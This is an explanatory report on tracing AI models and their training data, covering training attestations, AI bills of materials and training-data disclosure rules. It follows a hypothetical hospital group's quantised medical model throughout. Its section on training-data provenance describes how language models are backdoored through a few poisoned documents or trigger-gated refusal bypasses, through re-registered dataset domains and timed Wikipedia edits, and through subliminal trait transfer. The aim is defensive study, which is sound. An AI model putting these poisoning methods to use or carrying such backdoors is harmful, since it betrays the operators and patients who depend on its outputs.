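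A second training run would probably not give the same weights, because the sum of rounded numbers depends on the order in which they are added. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A graphics processor divides long sums among many threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the last step produced, so small differences carry forward.

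Engineers can force a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that doing so slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight processors. Forcing a fixed order is harder for larger models, whose individual layers are often split across several processors. When layers are split this way, the available deterministic settings cut the speed of some communication between processors by 64% to 89%.

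Anyone rebuilding the model would also need the training data, which the maker may regard as a trade secret or have no right to share. The medical vendor, for instance, could hardly give its clinical texts to several outsiders so that they could check its work.

The main substitutes differ in what they prove and in whom the operator still has to trust.

| Method | What it proves | To whom | Main cost |
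|---|---|---|---|
| Build record | What the training platform reported running | Anyone who trusts the platform | Training on a suitable platform |
| Spot-checked training log | That the declared steps very probably produced the weights | Anyone with the log, the starting state and the final weights | Somewhat slower training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a secret model or training step gives a stated result | Anyone with the proof and the public inputs | A great deal of computation |
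| Secure hardware | That a particular program ran on particular inputs | Anyone who trusts the chip maker | Special chips and a review of the program |

### Build records and signed claims

SLSA's build records can be checked without repeating the build, so their value as proof depends on how hard they are to forge. According to SLSA's *Build* levels, level 1 records are easy to forge and mainly help to catch mistakes. Forging level 2 records requires a deliberate attack, which may be easy, but having to attack will deter employees who could be fired for it. Forging level 3 records requires exploiting a weakness in the build platform, which is beyond most attackers.

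In 2023 Google proposed using the same records for models, treating training as the build and the dataset as a dependency. If someone found a flaw in a training library, users could then quickly identify the models that need retraining. But the existing platforms that Google recommended were suited only to training without graphics processors or similar chips, which excludes practically all large models. Adoption has been slow. The abstract of an October 2026 talk, published by OpenSSF (2026), describes AI models as still outside SLSA and similar frameworks, and lists unverifiable training environments among the gaps.

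*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training record should contain, including versions or hashes of the datasets, the training code and its software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of processor, and a hash of the training log. The trainer signs the record together with a hash of the finished model, so nobody can pass it off as another model's record. A program run by the operator then admits, quarantines or blocks the model according to the evidence. This would at least make missing records visible, but Tan and colleagues have not yet published measurements of how well it works.

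*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a more ambitious approach, a chain of signed records that each contain the hash of the one before. It is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, and the IETF has not adopted it.

1. The trainer hashes every document in the training data, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the Merkle root, and signs it.
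2. The trainer signs the hash of the finished weights.
3. Anyone who quantises the model signs the hashes of the original, the quantised file and the quantising tool, along with the rounding error in each layer.
4. The company that runs the model signs a record of which weights it has loaded on which hardware.
5. The server signs each answer it gives.

An operator using a hosted model could follow this chain from an answer back to the training data. With the Merkle root, the trainer could also show that a particular document was in a collection of 15 million by revealing about 24 hashes and none of the other documents.

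A trainer could sign a list of well-chosen documents and train on something else. Liu and Tsai also object that the quantisation record doesn't have to include the calibration data, and that a rebuilder can't work out from a hash of the quantising tool how to make an equivalent for another platform. The March 2026 version of the draft uses P-256 signatures throughout and leaves post-quantum replacements to later versions, which now looks like a serious weakness.

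### Training logs that others can spot-check

A checker could repeat small parts of a training run instead of the whole run. Proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, uses this idea. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes it as a search for evidence that the training trajectory is genuine. The trainer saves copies of the weights during training and records the data used between them. The checker then picks some of the saved copies, trains each one on the recorded data, and tests whether the result approximately matches the next copy. The copies take up a lot of space. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that each copy of a model with 405 billion weights needs about 810 gigabytes, or 81 terabytes for 100 steps.

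Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a statistical method in 2023 for checking a model's declared training data. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than others, so saved copies of its weights contain traces of the order in which it saw the data. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that these traces can support a claim that the model learned from the declared data, but don't rule out that someone added other data as well. An operator worried about poisoning needs to know whether that happened.

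Liu and Sharma's own system records every training step. Each entry in the log contains a fingerprint of the weights before the step, a hash of the data, and a fingerprint of the weights afterwards. The entries form a chain, so nobody can remove or change one without breaking it. The system then replays randomly chosen steps to test whether the declared training procedure gives the recorded result. If it replays each step with probability *p*, the chance that it misses all of *k* false steps is

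(1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, replay would miss all of 300 false steps about 5% of the time, but it would miss a single false step 99% of the time. The fingerprints are meant to partly make up for this. To compute one, the system multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of numbers and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that leaves this product the same must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier for other checks to catch. They also keep the computation small enough to run at every step.

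The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the reference run with the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A company like the medical vendor could afford that, though nobody has shown that the figures hold for models hundreds of times larger. With the log and the final weights, an operator could check whether the training data included a particular document, such as a question from the test it plans to use. Confirming that the trainer left a document out requires access to the training data as well.

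A disguised program runs on the trainer's own computers and signs the log. The low overhead depends on the fairly strong assumption that the trainer cannot imitate, extract or alter this program. A determined trainer with full control of the machines might eventually do so. Liu and Sharma's design also allows a cryptographic proof in place of the disguised program, but they chose the program for speed.

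### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. In principle, a supplier could use one to prove that it had trained a model as declared, even to an operator who isn't allowed to see the data or the weights. But proving every training step is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe another that takes about 250 seconds per step to prove the training of an adapter for a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a modest run of 1,000 steps would need nearly three days of proving.

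Liang and colleagues avoid this by having the supplier prove a fact about the finished model. An auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts medical text. The supplier then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the supplier can't tune the model to them. The supplier runs the model on these texts and proves that the committed weights achieve the stated score.

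The prototype took 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the parts of the calculation it covers. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The hospital group could use such a proof to confirm a vendor's claimed test score, but not to learn which data the vendor used. The proof applies to a version of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so the score may differ slightly from that of the model in service.

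Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs of the training itself are possible even for the largest models. In their design, the trainer commits in advance to the data, starting weights and model design, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. A device installed by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to fabricate a training run. The auditor then demands proofs for randomly chosen steps. The researchers estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the arithmetic has to be deterministic, and that a working prototype would take about three years. They also list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or model designs that use only some of the weights for each word, and many current models depend on one or both.

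### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program, then signs a statement that this program ran, using a hardware-protected key. If the program also hashes its inputs and output, the statement can connect a model to the code and data that produced it.

A supplier could use such hardware to train on private data and show outsiders only the hashes. The volunteer could use it to quantise a model in a setting where exact rebuilding fails. Liu and Tsai recommend hardware statements only as a fallback for such cases, because anyone can check the result of a rebuild on their own machine, whereas they have to trust the chip to accept a hardware statement. They also note that the statement shows that an approved program ran on the stated inputs, but someone still has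 to read the program's code to check that it is correct.

Trusting the chip is harder for governments dealing with each other than for a hospital group that already depends on the same manufacturers for its computers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that only a handful of companies make the necessary chips, and they doubt that countries would base an international agreement on one firm's products. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

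## What should a bill of materials for an AI system record?

Signatures, rebuilds and training records each cover a single model. An operator with many systems also needs a list of which models it runs, where they run and what went into each one. When someone announces a flaw, the operator can search the list for the affected model, as it would search a software bill of materials (SBOM) for an affected library.

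The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on 29 July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries. It sets out what an SBOM should record for each component: the name, version, producer, identifiers, hash and licence, and the other components it depends on. An operator should also be able to rule out a new flaw if the flawed component is not on the list. The list therefore has to include components of components, whereas the 2021 edition called for only the top level.

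CISA applies these elements to AI software but adds none for it, and two of its rules fit models badly. An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, which arguably include weights. CISA also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The hospital group's 4-bit medical model needs its serving software to operate, but not the vendor's full-precision model. A list could therefore omit the vendor and still follow CISA's rules.

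### The G7 elements

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cyber security agencies, published a list of what a bill of materials for an AI system should record. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system, its components and how data flows between them |
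| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, contents and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

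The elements are voluntary and add to the general minimum elements instead of replacing them. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, expects the list to change as AI develops.

For tracing, the most useful model elements are the identifier, version, producer, hash, lineage and training properties. An operator can use the identifier, version and hash together to identify exactly which file it has. Lineage covers the models from which a model was derived, and training properties cover how its makers trained and fine-tuned it. For datasets, the most useful elements are the identifier, hash and provenance, which includes the original sources, the collection method and any cleaning or labelling. The list also has an element for whether a dataset derives largely from another.

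Lineage has no element of its own. The working group put it inside "model description", together with the model's capabilities and limitations, so a supplier could record it in a paragraph that a search program can't interpret. It would fit better in the metadata cluster's dependency element, which can also record that one component derives largely from another. Quantisation has no element either, though an author could mention it under "model properties".

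The G7 and CISA lists also differ on how many producers a component can have. The G7 list allows several for a model, such as the companies that did the pre-training and the fine-tuning, while CISA asks for exactly one per component. CISA's rule seems better for tracing, as long as each ancestor gets its own entry. A reader can't tell who did what if the volunteer, the vendor and the AI company are all listed as producers of the 4-bit copy.

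### An entry for the hospital group's model

The hospital group could write the following entry for the 4-bit copy, assuming the volunteer and the vendor answer some questions but the vendor keeps its dataset private.

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Repository address | Hospital group |
| Version | Git identifier of the pinned version | Hospital group |
| Hash | Computed from the weights file | Hospital group |
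| Producer | The volunteer's account | Hospital group |
| Precision | 4-bit, with the recipe from the file header | Hospital group |
| Parent model | Vendor's medical model, version 2, with its hash | Volunteer |
| Build settings of the quantising software | Unknown | Nobody recorded them |
| Parent's training | Fine-tuning on clinical text | Vendor |
| Parent's dataset | Withheld | Vendor |
| Grandparent model | Open-weight base, exact release | Vendor |
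| Grandparent's training data | Withheld | AI company |
| Cleaning of data feeds before the AI company bought them | Unknown | Nobody recorded it |

The hospital group can fill in the first five rows without help. The volunteer's web page probably names the vendor's model, but only the volunteer knows which version was converted.

Suppose the vendor announces that version 2 of its model gives wrong doses for a children's medicine. If the hospital group's inventory lists only the volunteer's file, a search for the vendor's model may find nothing. If the parent row is filled in, the search finds the 4-bit copy, and the hash shows which servers hold that exact file. If the flaw were in the base model, the search would need the grandparent row.

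The entry separates "unknown" from "withheld" because CISA asks authors to say which one applies. If information is withheld, someone has it, so the hospital group can ask about it in an emergency. CISA adds that organisations may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

The hosted model's entry would be much shorter. The hospital group could record the supplier, the model's name and version, and the address it sends requests to, but it would have to mark the hash as unknown.

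### CycloneDX and SPDX

An inventory of any size has to be readable by software, and CISA names two widely used formats for this, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added separate sets of fields for models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group with more than 90 participants chose them. The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 20 for models and 18 for datasets. It made only 11 compulsory because it thought a short list would be easier to adopt. The dataset fields include the collection process, preprocessing, known bias and sensitive personal information. The group left fields for configuration and deployment to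 a later version.

CycloneDX can list a model or dataset as a component alongside software libraries. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample entry for a model that predicts cancer risk. The model's name, version and hash go into ordinary CycloneDX fields, while its training dataset and quantisation setting go into extra fields that the researchers defined. Extra fields add flexibility, but another organisation's search tool wouldn't be set up to check them.

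According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations tend to prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automated builds. For the hospital group, the choice matters less than having a tool that reads both, because its suppliers will probably not all use the same format.

### Written, scanned or captured

Most information about a model starts in a model card that its maker writes by hand. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, who generally described their methods of tracing AI systems as improvised and inadequate. An engineer at a startup said, "we usually deprioritize documentation," and added that they then spend a lot of time explaining things nobody wrote down.

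A scanner saves some of this work by reading a model's public page and files and copying what it finds into a bill of materials. At one large multinational software company, this kind of automatic collection could fill 40% of the SPDX fields for models made by others. Scanners can only copy what the maker disclosed, including any mistakes.

Software can also record the parts of a system while it runs. Radanliev and colleagues built a tool that logs each library and model file an analysis loads, then looks up the libraries in public vulnerability databases. In controlled tests on 17 workflows, 96.2% of the vulnerabilities it reported were correct matches, and it found 91.4% of those it should have found. Undocumented dependencies and unclear version numbers caused some of the misses, so a clean report will sometimes be wrong, even for ordinary software. The tool also can't record how a model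 was trained before it arrived.

That information has to be recorded during training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training service that makes such a record for every job.

1. The user uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but no program code.
2. The service trains the model in a sealed-off software environment.
3. It hashes the inputs, the finished model and the logs, and lists the hashes in a signed in-toto statement.
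4. It writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format, links it to the statement and signs it too.

Anyone with the service's public key can check the record and compare it with the files. In the tests, this exposed any unauthorised change to the files. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. But the models were small, and hashing the weights and dataset of a large language model would take much longer.

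The trainer can't falsify the record without breaking into the service, because the service observes the training. However, users can't run their own training code, which rules out most serious model development. The prototype supports only classification and regression, and only with the TensorFlow library. Operators also have to trust whoever runs the service and holds its signing key. The service would accept a poisoned dataset in a valid format.

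*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) focuses on linking records. Its design has separate signed records for each dataset, the training code, the weights, the configuration and the software that runs the model. Each record points to the ones it depends on. If someone finds a flaw in a training library, an operator could follow the links from the library to the training code, then to the weights and the systems that use them. An ordinary SBOM for the running system would miss this connection, because the training library isn't in that system.

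Safronov and colleagues released software for their design but compared it with other formats only by argument, and parts of the comparison are doubtful. They say that SPDX has no specific structure for datasets, but SPDX 3.0 had introduced one the year before. They also list detecting data poisoning as a use, but hashes can't reveal poisoning that happened before anyone signed the dataset. For very large datasets, they suggest signing only a sample. Like spot-checking a quantised file, this would probably miss changes to only a few documents.

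### How complete the records are

The largest measurement so far comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and ran an OWASP scanner on them to generate a bill of materials for every one. The scanner scores each record out of 100:

score = *P* × Σ *W*ᵢ × (fields present in category *i*) / (fields in category *i*)

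Here *W*ᵢ is the weight of each of five categories, and *P* is a penalty for missing important fields. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

The average score of 54.3 overstates how complete the records are. One category, worth 20 points, covers items such as the format's name and the record's serial number. The scanner writes these itself, so every model got full marks for them. Without penalties the average would have been about 57, so roughly a third of the points came from this category. The score also counts a field as present whatever it contains. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

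| Information | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

Several other fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every record. Model cards often discuss intended use, so the scanner probably failed to extract these fields, since makers can't all have omitted them. Erfan and colleagues don't report on the model's hash or its base model, the two fields the hospital group would need most.

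Many of the 269 records with the top score were for quantised models in GGUF format, the kind the hospital group uses. Yet none of the GGUF files that Liu and Tsai examined came with enough information to rebuild the file. The two samples were different, but a high score evidently doesn't mean that an operator can trace how the file was made.

Erfan and colleagues measured whether information was present, not whether it was accurate. Checking a dataset entry, for example, would require evidence from the training run, which outsiders don't have for most public models.

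### Why suppliers might not bother

The supplier bears the burden of a full record, while others get most of the benefit. Disclosing the training data may help competitors and any copyright holders considering a lawsuit. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest commercial suppliers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Records for some of the most widely used models will therefore have the worst gaps.

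Friedman, who led work on SBOMs in the US government, and Leiserson would keep those fields in the standard anyway and have suppliers mark them as missing. They propose working on supply and demand together.

On the supply side, they want industry, governments and users to agree on a short list of fields that suppliers can realistically fill. They don't think the G7 list is suitable, because it is voluntary and some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. Their own starting list has separate fields for the supplier that provided the model to the operator and the organisation that originally created it. That distinction would improve the hospital group's entry.

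Buyers and regulators could act before anyone agrees on what a bill of materials should list. A contract could require a supplier to keep an internal inventory and to find out promptly whether a newly announced flaw affects its product. The supplier could protect its secrets by keeping the inventory private. The payment card industry's security standard already requires companies to keep an inventory of the third-party components in their custom software. A customer could also ask a narrow question, such as whether any of the training data came from outside a data protection regime, and accept a signed answer.

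Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that this depends on the supplier's word and leaves customers asking questions one at a time during an emergency. They see it as a step towards requiring full bills of materials. Requiring those immediately could lead each customer to demand a different version. Their model legislation allows 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to put them into government contracts.

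The plan should work best where operators pay their suppliers. The hospital group could write such terms into its contract for the hosted model, but it has no contract with the volunteer or the medical vendor. For free models, it would probably help more if sharing sites generated most of the record automatically, as package sites have begun to do with attestations.

Suppliers have some reasons of their own to keep records. At the multinational that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe, the SPDX fields could supply all the information needed to complete the company's internal ethics and legal checklists. A supplier that already fills in such checklists could produce much of a bill of materials from the same work.

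### Stale and false entries

CISA expects a new SBOM with every new version of a product. It acknowledges that a hosted service may change so often that the SBOMs could overwhelm both supplier and customer, and suggests letting customers fetch a current snapshot automatically. Friedman and Leiserson note that AI agents may choose tools and outside data while they work, so a bill of materials can list an agent's components but not everything it will use.

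The problem is smaller for a downloaded model. If the hospital group pins the 4-bit copy to one version, its hash and parent will not change, but its known flaws will, so the G7 list specifies a link to a vulnerability database instead of a fixed list of flaws. Corrections are harder to spread, because if the volunteer discovers that the parent was version 1 and not version 2, everyone who copied the old entry needs the new one. Safronov and colleagues have not yet designed a way to withdraw a signed record that turns out to be wrong.

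A signed entry can still be false, and CISA's minimum elements don't cover accuracy or completeness. Suppose the medical vendor signs a dataset list that omits a scraped web forum. If the vendor had sold the model, the customer could at least use the signed list as evidence of a breach of contract. If the vendor had trained the model through a service like AIBoMGen, the record would contain a hash of the data used for training, but someone would still have to inspect that data to find the forum.

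The hospital group should therefore record where it got each entry, although the G7 list has no element for this. It computed the hash itself, copied the parent's name from the volunteer's web page, and has only the vendor's word for the training method. If the vendor announces a flaw in version 2, the group will then know to check the parent entry before deciding that its own copy is safe.

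## How can the origin of training data be recorded and protected?

A hash can later prove which dataset the medical vendor trained on, but the vendor needs records of individual documents to find out whether that dataset contained something harmful. It has to make these records before training, because nobody can recover them from the finished weights. The records have to cover every document, since a very small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

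### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that, at least for simple backdoors, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples regardless of the size of the model or its training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, for example 0.1%. If attacks required a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more of it.

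Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with more or less clean data.

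The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

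Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's models, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The medical vendor therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute a few bad documents.

The experiment did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. More complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a task only in certain situations, might take more documents to teach. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Commercial models go through a lot of further training, so 250 documents may not be enough to compromise one.

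Reading a random sample of the data is a poor way to find so few documents. If documents in the largest training set averaged 1,000 tokens, it would contain about 260 million. Someone would have to read roughly 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would then have to recognise it. A developer is more likely to learn of a poisoned page from a public warning and then search for it.

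### Datasets that change after review

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption, because storing and sharing the images themselves would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy law. One such list, LAION-5B, covers five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train on it downloads the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list.

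*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. If a website's owner fails to renew its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. This is much like re-registering an abandoned Hugging Face account. The list doesn't change, so a signature on it would still be valid.

For $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough web domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or in COYO-700M, another large list of image addresses. Collecting the addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

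To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image-recognition model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

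### What hashes and stored copies can protect

The maintainers of a list can prevent this attack by publishing a hash of each image alongside its address, so that users can discard any image that no longer matches. The maintainers of six large datasets added such hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

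The main drawback is that a hash check rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures, along with attacks. Carlini and colleagues had the original images from a 2018 list of 3.3 million image addresses. Of those addresses, 2.9 million still returned an image in 2023, but only 1.1 million of the images matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes.

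Keeping a copy of the data avoids this loss. A text dataset of 260 billion tokens takes up only about a terabyte, but an image dataset can take up hundreds of terabytes, and the developer may have no right to share the copy with anyone who wants to check it.

Neither method helps if the data was already poisoned when someone copied it. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and many developers train on them. In 2022 the snapshot program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise the article just before. Moderators would soon undo the edit, but the snapshot would keep it, and everyone who downloaded the snapshot would get the vandalised article in a file with the correct hash.

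Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else interfered, though limits on editing speed would probably reduce that a lot. They suggested holding each snapshot back and applying the moderators' corrections before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The web as a whole has no equivalent defense because nobody moderates most pages.

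### A record for one page

Suppose the medical vendor trained version 2 of its model partly on pages from a parents' forum. In May, security researchers warn that someone planted false doses on one forum page between 3 and 9 March, and publish a copy of the poisoned page. The vendor looks up its record for that page.

| Field | Entry | What the vendor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | forum.example/child-doses | Whether it collected the page at all |
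| Retrieval time | 5 March, 14:10 UTC | Whether the false doses were there at the time |
| Hash of the page as downloaded | 7c1e… | Whether it has exactly the published version |
| Licence | None stated | Whether it may share its copy with investigators |
| Filters applied | Menu removal, duplicate removal, medical-topic filter; page kept | Whether the page reached the training set |
| Hash of the text after filtering | a94f… | Which entry in the training set to examine |

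The address shows that the vendor collected the page, and the retrieval time makes it likely that the page contained the false doses. If the hash matches that of the published copy, the page certainly contained them. A mismatch would not show that the doses were absent, because a changed visitor counter or advertisement would also alter the hash. Someone would then have to read the stored copy.

The vendor could have ruled the page out if its records had contained different entries. A retrieval time of 20 February would mean that the vendor collected the page before this attack, if the researchers have the dates right. If the topic filter had dropped the page, the vendor could tell its customers that version 2 was not trained on it. Without any records, the vendor could only say that it had used the forum.

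These records take up little space. At 300 bytes each, records for 260 million documents would need 78 gigabytes, less than a tenth of what the text itself takes up. ETSI's security standard also has a rule on recording sources.

Licences are harder to record correctly than addresses or times, because developers often copy them from someone else's description. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets, and documented missing and wrong licences. Legal and AI experts helped trace each dataset back to its sources, and the project released a tool for filtering datasets by the audit's findings. Errors spread easily when people combine datasets. If someone merges ten datasets and uploads the result under a single licence, the next user may never learn that one of them allowed only research use.

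### Where the trail breaks

Developers process documents heavily between collection and training, and each stage can separate a document from its record.

Deduplication removes repeated text. If the same dosing advice appears on five websites, a program keeps one copy and usually discards the others along with their addresses. A later search for one of the four discarded addresses will find nothing, even though the model trained on that text. To prevent this, the developer has to keep all five addresses with the remaining copy.

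Filtering changes the text as well as selecting it. Programs strip out menus and advertisements, and some delete paragraphs. The text that reaches the model then has a different hash from the original page, so a record needs both hashes to connect them. The developer also needs to record the version of each filter, because a newer version may keep pages that the old one dropped.

Developers combine many datasets for training, repeating some and using only a sample of others. A document in a source dataset may not be in the sample, and even if it is, the training run may stop before reaching it. A dataset's name also may not show where its data came from. Carlini and colleagues note that the Public Multimodal Dataset and LAION-Aesthetics draw almost all their images from LAION-2B-en. A developer who used either would have to know this to see that a warning about LAION-2B-en applied to their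 dataset.

Synthetic data has no source page, so the nearest thing to a source is the model that generated it and the instructions that model received. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that shows why this information matters. They told a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

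Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers reported it in one of Google's Gemma models. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of training adapters. Even if that is right, the risk would still apply to the many companies that fine-tune with LoRA.

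A reviewer who read the number sequences would find nothing about cats, and neither would a keyword filter. A harmful trait in the teacher would be just as hard to spot, so the developer would have no reason to remove the data. But if the record names the teacher and its version, the developer can look up every dataset that teacher generated, and every model trained on them, when someone finds a flaw in it. Removing the flaw's effects from those models is a separate and harder problem.

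### What suppliers must publish

Even a supplier with excellent records may keep them private. The European Union and California now require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but mainly to help copyright holders and the public rather than operators tracing a flaw.

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content for every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source ones. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the requirement applies to models released on or after 2 August 2025, and makers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the required contents.

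California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system, for instance by fine-tuning it.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets, less detail on private ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
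| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies | No separate item |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, with ranges allowed |
| Collection period | Required for scraped data | Required |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Whether the developer used any |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

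The EU summary is more useful for tracing. A company that modifies a model enough to become its legal provider must name the original model but only has to describe the data it added, so a reader can follow the chain from one summary to the next. Naming the models that generated synthetic data helps in the same way. But the Commission doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and the AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

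*EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that developers couldn't tell whether, for the list of websites, to count the top 10% separately for each type of content or for all types together. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones so that the 2027 deadline would still apply.

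### How far suppliers have complied

Compliance with the EU rule started slowly, but the prospect of enforcement seems to have helped. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in early August. By the start of December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the researchers found none.

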